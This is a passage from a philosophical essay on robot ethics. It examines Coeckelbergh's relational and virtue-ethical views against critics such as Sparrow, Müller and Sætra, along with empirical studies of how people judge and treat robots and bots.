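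One could reply that vice belongs to a practice as a failure within it. MacIntyre accepts that a great violinist may be vicious and a great chess player mean-spirited, although such people rely on the virtues of others to keep the practice going. He also distinguishes practices, such as chess, from institutions, such as chess clubs, which have to concern themselves with money and status and can therefore corrupt the practices they support. Ken's football club might care so much about winning that it teaches boys to despise anyone weak. MacIntyre could then say that Ken learned cruelty from the club rather than from football itself.

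This reply doesn't cover groups that are good at being cruel. The philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom discusses what Elizabeth Frazer and Nicola Lacey, two feminist critics of MacIntyre, called "the problem of evil practices". A gang of boys might turn bullying into an art, with admired experts and high standards for newcomers. The gang seems to meet much of MacIntyre's definition, and courage and honesty among its members would make them better bullies. We need a standard from outside the gang to condemn it.

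For MacIntyre, the concept of a practice is only the first of three stages in explaining virtue, followed by the narrative order of a whole human life and then by a moral tradition. Coeckelbergh mentions tradition but relies mainly on practices. He can therefore explain how Ken's cruelty is social, but not what makes it a vice. To explain that, he still needs the judgment that cruelty is bad, which Sparrow's account also starts from.

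### Sharing the blame

Coeckelbergh denies that Ken has an excuse for his kick, even if society choreographed it. He describes abuse as both an individual moral failure and a failure of the social environment. He adds that being aware of how our surroundings shape us helps us to exercise responsibility, and that an abuser need not stay vicious.

This is convincing about the future, because Ken's coach can stop making his jokes once someone tells him what the boys are learning from them. It is less convincing about what Ken has already done. In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021), his reply to Sparrow, Coeckelbergh argues that vice must be intentional, and that if someone has acquired a bad habit unintentionally, "then probably it is not vicious in the first place". But according to Bourdieu, we acquire much of our habitus without consciously aiming at anything. So the more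 of Ken's behaviour Coeckelbergh explains by habitus, the less reason he has to call it a vice.

He could partly avoid this problem by distinguishing the kick from the habit. Ken never chose to become a boy who kicks things, but he did mean to kick the robot. We usually hold adults responsible for what they do on purpose, even when their upbringing explains why they wanted to do it. The men who vandalised Samantha therefore have no excuse, whatever they had learned about women. It is harder to blame someone for a contemptuous gesture she doesn't notice making, and Bourdieu's concept draws attention to just this kind of conduct.

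In *Quipping Equipment* (2022), von Xylander makes almost the opposite complaint, that Coeckelbergh remains too focused on the individual. For Bourdieu, even a person's uniqueness depends on their position in social structures. Von Xylander argues that Coeckelbergh "inverts" Bourdieu by treating habits as expressions of individual agency, and that he combines Bourdieu's ideas with MacIntyre's although the two positions do not align.

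Her objection has some force, since Coeckelbergh ends by inviting us to question our personal habits. But he says we have to change whole practices too, and he can borrow a concept from Bourdieu without accepting the rest of his sociology. A more serious omission is that he doesn't say how much of a habit people can change by their own efforts. We would need to know this to divide responsibility between Ken and his club.

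### Whether treatment of robots carries over to people

Sparrow turned to virtue ethics to avoid predicting later conduct, and Coeckelbergh wants to keep this advantage. He says we can condemn Ken's kick without claiming that Ken will go on to kick people, as long as we see the kick as part of a history and future of habituation. But a habit is a tendency to act in similar ways again, so if kicking robots had no effect on what Ken was likely to do later, he would not be forming a habit.

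Coeckelbergh gives consequences still more weight in his reply to Sparrow, where he argues that virtue without any real-world consequences seems morally irrelevant. He imagines a totally isolated agent who cannot affect anything, and doubts that it would even make sense to call her virtuous.

The two papers are compatible if a character trait matters because of its usual consequences, even when a particular act that expresses it doesn't have them. A generous woman who gives money to a fraud is still generous, and her generosity matters because it usually helps someone. Similarly, Ken's kick could express a cruelty that matters because cruelty usually hurts someone, even if this kick leads to no harm.

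But this assumes that Ken's disposition is the same one that leads people to hurt each other. A boxer hits people every week and may be gentle at home, because his habit is limited to the ring. Ken may likewise have learned that it is acceptable to kick only robots. Coeckelbergh therefore doesn't need to predict what Ken will do next, but he still faces the more general question of whether habits formed with robots extend to people.

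There is little evidence on this. In 2024, *The AI Double Standard* noted that no one had yet studied whether moral attitudes towards AI spill over in this way. Abuse is also difficult to study directly, because an ethics board may reject an experiment that requires people to abuse a robot, and participants who know they are being watched are unlikely to bully one of their own accord.

The best recent evidence concerns cooperation instead of cruelty. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two experiments with 4,171 American adults, who played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The partner was always a program, but the experimenters told some participants it was a bot and others it was a human. Everyone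 then played ten more rounds with a real person.

People who had played with a "bot" cooperated less with the real person afterwards. Their odds of cooperating were 52% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second. In the first experiment, they were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was real, which might explain the result. When the second experiment paired people differently, this gap in suspicion disappeared, but cooperation was still lower. Participants also reported less empathy towards a bot than towards a supposed human, which accounted for part of the effect.

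The program's strategy also affected how much people later cooperated with the real person, regardless of whether they had thought the program was a bot or a human. People gradually became less cooperative after playing with a program that always betrayed them. They became more cooperative after playing with one that cooperated at first and then copied their moves, though in the second experiment this benefit faded about halfway through the new game.

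These results show that people don't keep their dealings with machines entirely separate from their dealings with each other. But they are not evidence that *mistreating* a machine makes people treat humans worse. Having a bot as a partner lowered later cooperation even after Harrell and Traeger controlled for how participants had behaved in the first game. We also can't learn much from twenty rounds of a game about habits that form over years.

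Treating machines more like people may not make us kinder to each other. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* reports that people tend to see AI with strong emotional intelligence as more humanlike, but may then see other humans as less human and become more likely to mistreat them. If so, a robot that Ken would never want to kick could still lead him to treat his friends worse.

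## Whether it matters what the robot really is

In both 2021 papers, Coeckelbergh aims to let people decide how to treat a robot without first finding out what it is really like. Critics have argued that the robot's nature still matters. Sparrow argues from within virtue ethics that kindness requires someone who can benefit from it. Others argue that relations themselves depend on properties, or that without appeal to properties any opinion about moral standing is as good as any other.

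### Kindness to a robot dog

Sparrow compares the man who beats his robot dog with an owner who pats his every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it kindly. He condemns the beating and thinks cruelty to robots can be real vice, but he finds nothing admirable in the patting and doesn't consider kindness to robots real virtue.

One reason Sparrow gives for this asymmetry is that we are rightly slower to credit virtue than to condemn vice. Following Aristotle, he says that there are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, so an apparent virtue is more likely to be fake. Overlooking a vice also does more damage than overlooking a virtue, because vicious people who go unnoticed carry on as before. We judge failed attempts in a similar way. A bungled attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but if someone's attempt to help was never likely to work, we start to doubt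 that she really wanted to help. So the man with the baseball bat is still cruel even though he can't hurt the dog, but patting the dog deserves less credit.

Sparrow admits that patting a robot dog is some evidence of a kind disposition. But he argues that it isn't virtuous at all, because, according to Aristotle, nobody has any virtue without practical wisdom. Practical wisdom requires seeing what a situation calls for and knowing what a good human life is and how the world works. Kindness aims at the welfare of sentient creatures, and a person with practical wisdom knows that a robot dog isn't one and that patting it does nothing for anyone's welfare. Vice doesn't require practical wisdom, since a foolish person can be cruel, though he may be less effective at it.

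Sparrow allows some exceptions. A woman who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be feeling concern for real dogs, in which case her wince is evidence of kindness. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog may also be kind in patting it. In 2020 he thought we were a long way from building robots that anyone could reasonably mistake for animals or people for more than a moment. This is probably still true of robot dogs, but people exchanging messages online can now easily mistake a program for a human.

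The comparison with attempted murder is less convincing. A would-be murderer believes that his victim is alive, whereas the man with the bat knows that his dog is a machine and enjoys pretending to hurt it. If enjoying this pretence reveals something bad about him, it is not obvious why enjoying a pretence of kindness reveals nothing good. Sparrow could answer that cruelty lies partly in what a person enjoys, while kindness lies in attending to what another creature needs. That is plausible, but it makes his case depend almost entirely on practical wisdom.

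### Coeckelbergh's replies to Sparrow

Coeckelbergh replies that even if people are slow to praise kindness, they *ought* to praise it more. This misses Sparrow's point, because Sparrow argues that the asymmetry is how things should be.

His reply about knowledge is better. Since Coeckelbergh holds that vice must be intentional, he thinks a vicious person also has to know what she is doing, to what, and why it is wrong. On his view, if ignorance prevents virtue, it should prevent vice too. He is partly right, since Ken isn't being cruel to a robot if he thinks he is kicking a ball. But Sparrow only needs to say that vice doesn't require *wisdom*, which is much more than knowing what one is kicking. Coeckelbergh also asks too much when he requires vicious people to know that they are doing wrong, since many cruel people think their victims deserve it, and this doesn't make them less cruel.

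He also asks how many false beliefs it takes to spoil a kind act. Someone might know that a robot is a machine but wrongly think it is intelligent, when a person is operating it by remote control. Sparrow can reply that the only belief that matters is that the recipient can benefit. But Coeckelbergh then imagines a person who is kind to a robot because she thinks that "kindness leads to more kindness". She doesn't rely on the belief that the robot can benefit, and she need not have any false beliefs about it.

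She might, for example, practise kindness on a robot now in order to be kind to people later, as pilots learn to fly in simulators. She would know what she was doing and have a sensible goal, so she does not seem to lack practical wisdom. But Coeckelbergh finds this argument problematic, because it assumes a strict distinction between training a virtue and exercising it. He is more inclined to say that her kindness is already real, just as the pilot is really training to fly.

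Sparrow can accept nearly all of this. He says his intuition doesn't rule out becoming kind by practising on a robot, and he allows that there might be a case for designing robots that encourage such practice. But he denies that the practice is itself kind, just as a pilot can acquire a real skill in a simulator without flying a plane. The simulator argument is therefore compatible with Sparrow's thesis but makes it less important. Parents who give their daughter a robot pet to prepare her for a real one want her to become kind, and they needn't decide whether her treatment of the robot is itself kind.

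Whether this works depends on how the simulator responds to mistakes. A simulated plane crashes when the pilot makes a serious one, but a robot dog that wags its tail at every hug doesn't teach a child that a real dog may want to be left alone.

Coeckelbergh's most interesting reply is that by asking what the recipient needs, Sparrow makes the robot's properties relevant again, when virtue ethics was meant to make them irrelevant. He is right that the question makes them relevant, but Sparrow never tried to exclude them, since he assumes throughout that robots feel nothing. Coeckelbergh wanted to do without properties, so this is mainly a problem for his own project. He had raised the same problem against virtue ethics himself in 2010.

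Coeckelbergh also considers whether Sparrow could say that kindness is directed at the recipient but based in the agent. He objects that this view still leaves open what the recipient's properties and standing are. But that view is very close to what he took from Levinas in the paper on Teddy Bear 2.0, so his objection applies there as well.

Finally, Coeckelbergh asks who decides what is real. A robotics company wants its customers to see its robot as a "friend", while others insist that it is just a machine. White men long asserted that women, non-white people and animals had fewer or different needs than they did. This history is a good reason to be modest about what we claim to know. But those assertions were false, which is a large part of what was wrong with them. If there were no fact about what a robot is, nobody could rightly accuse the company of misleading Ruth.

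### An experiment on praise and blame

Sparrow had not tested how many people share his intuitions, though audiences at his talks often seemed to. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiment on the question in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 40 short stories about people dealing with robots, one for each of four virtues (prudence, justice, courage and temperance) at each of ten levels of moral permissibility. Near the bottom, Grace trips a robot that is cleaning a hallway and laughs when it falls. Higher up, Emma shares her umbrella with a robot that mustn't get wet. At the top, Zoe runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

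The 146 participants, all adults in the United States, each read the four stories from a single level. They rated the main character's virtue on 24 items and then rated the behaviour on three. Wang and colleagues plotted the virtue ratings against the permissibility ratings. As they understood Sparrow, the curve should be steep for cruelty and flatten out for kindness. But a cubic curve fitted best and accounted for about half of the variation. Wang and colleagues count cubic curves as symmetrical, and they concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

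This doesn't follow, because any cubic curve is symmetrical about its own midpoint. If f(x) = ax³ + bx² + cx + d, the midpoint is at h = −b/3a, and for every distance t,

f(h + t) − f(h) = f(h) − f(h − t).

So the curve changes by the same amount on either side of h, whatever the data. To test Sparrow's thesis, the researchers would have to show that h falls at morally neutral behaviour and that people's judgement there is also neutral. They also count quadratic curves as symmetrical, although one arm of a parabola can have the same shape they drew for Sparrow's thesis.

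The average ratings are more informative. On a scale from 1 to 10, the virtue ratings averaged about 3.1 at the lowest level and 7.9 at the highest, which are equally far from the middle of the scale. One level in from each end, the averages were about 3.7 and 8.3, so the praise was stronger than the blame there. This counts against Sparrow if the best stories were as good as the worst were bad.

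The permissibility measure can't establish that. Its three items were about how permissible, right and praiseworthy the behaviour was, so the answers should have been consistent. But Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that researchers usually want to be at least 0.7, was only 0.288. Participants had to answer these "how" questions on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which may have confused them.

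The items for the four virtues had the opposite problem, correlating so closely that they formed a single factor. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants were simply judging how good or bad the behaviour was. Many of the items also have little to do with kindness, such as whether the character sets himself challenging goals.

The stories raise further doubts. In one, a faulty robot injures a worker and the supervisor deletes the safety warnings, so the ratings partly reflect how characters treat people. In others, a robot cries or expresses gratitude, so participants may have imagined robots with feelings, which Sparrow's thesis doesn't cover.

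A better experiment might show that few people share Sparrow's intuitions, which would matter because he addresses his paper mainly to readers who do. But evidence of how people judge would not show whether patting a robot dog is virtuous, because that depends on whether kindness needs a recipient who can benefit.

### Whether relations depend on properties

A broader objection to the relational approach as a whole is that how we relate to something seems to depend on its properties. Ruth, for example, talks to her bear partly because it turns its head and answers her. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh discuss three critics who argue this way. Sætra calls relationalism "a camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach", because what something is like determines how we relate to it. Abootaleb Safdari thinks Coeckelbergh risks slipping back into the approach he wanted to avoid. Sven Nyholm agrees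 that we don't usually work out what others are like before deciding how to treat them, but thinks their mental properties still help determine which treatment is appropriate.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never wanted to do without properties. Coeckelbergh had already allowed in 2010 that properties count as they appear to people within a relation. But they change the usual order, arguing that we first respond to another being as someone who counts and afterwards "find" the properties that justify our response. They add, in Kant's terms, that we have no access to what a thing is in itself. They therefore reverse Sætra's objection and call the properties approach a camouflaged form of relationalism.

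This is a good answer to Sætra, since what causes Ruth's attachment to the bear need not be what makes smashing it wrong. But people also find reasons for their attachments afterwards, so a man who has always eaten pigs and kept dogs is likely to decide that dogs are special.

It is a weaker answer to Nyholm, who asks which treatment is right, not in what order we think about it. Suppose Ruth's bear purrs whenever she squeezes it, and engineers then discover that squeezing causes it pain. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can say that the discovery changes how the bear appears to her, and so gives her a reason to stop. But Ruth learns that she has been hurting the bear for a year, and the pain mattered before it appeared to anyone. If things in themselves are inaccessible, that is equally true of the bear, an octopus and the man in the next room, so it can't help us decide how to treat any of them.

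### Müller's pencils

If moral standing depends on relations, and people relate to the same thing differently, there may be no right answer about who has it. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, reconstructs the relational argument as follows:

1. If I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility towards robots.
3. So robots have moral status.

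Müller likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with care. By the same reasoning, pencils have moral status, which he finds close to absurd. Replacing "I" with "we" doesn't help, because a society of pencil-worshippers can ask others to respect its pencils, but not to conclude that pencils have moral status. Likewise, we wouldn't conclude that red-haired women lack moral status because some society thinks so. Müller argues that on a relativist view, nobody could respond to a robot in the wrong way, and there could be no moral progress. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also name Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio as critics who fear that moral judgements would become inconsistent from one context to another.

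The charge of relativism doesn't apply to most of the arguments for indirect standing. Müller himself says that stepping on someone's pencil or teddy bear can be wrong because of what it does to the owner. He calls this "derived moral status", and notes that Coeckelbergh seems to have adopted a similar position. The attachment argument isn't relativist, because it assumes that Ruth matters whatever anyone thinks of her. Relativism becomes a serious problem when Coeckelbergh suggests that the standing of humans might be relational too.

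In the paper on Teddy Bear 2.0, Coeckelbergh answered that shared moral experience limits what people can come to agree on. He drew on Dewey, who saw moral theory as a method for dealing with human problems rather than a search for eternal truths. He added that appeals to absolute standards have not been stable either, since Kant was also confident that reason supported his view of dogs.

Experience can correct people, but we have to decide whose problems count before we can use Dewey's method to judge whether a practice solves a problem. Factory farming is a good way to produce cheap meat if we leave out the pigs. To say that it fails, we have to count what the pigs go through, and then we have already given them standing.

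### Moral status as something people do with words

Coeckelbergh gave a bolder answer in 2023. He began with the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that we use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. A couple who say their vows at a wedding are getting married, not reporting that they are married. John Searle applied this idea to social institutions, which he thought rest on declarations of the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as money, for example, because people collectively accept that it does.

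Coeckelbergh thinks that moral status works in a similar way. In his view, declaring human rights helps to create them, and does not just describe rights that people already had. Such acts also need repeating, because rights mean little if nobody affirms them when someone violates them. He takes this idea of repetition from Judith Butler, who argued that people create gender by repeatedly performing it.

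The weak version of this view explains how people come to treat a being as having moral status, but leaves open whether the being really has it. According to the strong version, moral status is nothing more than what people establish in this way. Coeckelbergh finds the weak version tempting but doubts that it is stable, because people who say what status a being *really* has are also trying to change how others act. His example is a dispute with Joanna Bryson, who objected on Twitter to the word "citizenship" in a paper he had co-written about the robot Sophia. He thinks it would be hard to explain why the discussion became so heated if both sides had only been describing a robot.

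He argues that the view avoids the crudest relativism, because once a community has established a being's status, that status is a social fact, like money, which nobody can abolish by ceasing to believe in it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that only some statements about moral status make sense within a given linguistic community. Coeckelbergh accepts that status may still vary between cultures.

But a social fact can be stable and unjust. Slavery lasted for centuries, and early abolitionists who declared that slaves were the equals of their owners convinced few people. Surely they were right before anyone agreed with them, but if moral status is only what a community has established, their declarations failed and there was nothing else for them to be right about. Coeckelbergh says that the majority is not necessarily right, but only the weak version leaves room for this.

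*Is moral status done with words?* (2024) makes a related objection, that treating claims about moral status as declarations undermines meaningful disagreement. On that view, if Ruth says the bear matters and her son says it doesn't, they would be like two people giving the same boat different names, and neither would be mistaken. The article proposes treating such claims as assertions instead. This seems right, and it is compatible with much of what Coeckelbergh says about politics, because Ruth can be trying to save her bear and still be right or wrong about what it is.

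In 2025, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh called their position a form of "ethical pluralism", a term they take from Charles Ess. On this view, different cultures interpret and apply shared norms differently. They also quote Robert Scott, who says relativism requires people to establish standards "cooperatively" and keep renewing them. Pluralism could explain why one society holds funerals for its robot dogs and another recycles them, although both condemn cruelty. It helps less when societies disagree about who counts morally, because then they may not share the relevant norm. Cooperation doesn't settle this either, since somebody has to decide who takes part. Slaves had no say in the standards of slave-owning societies, and if Ruth's bear did feel something, it would still be left out of setting the care home's standards.
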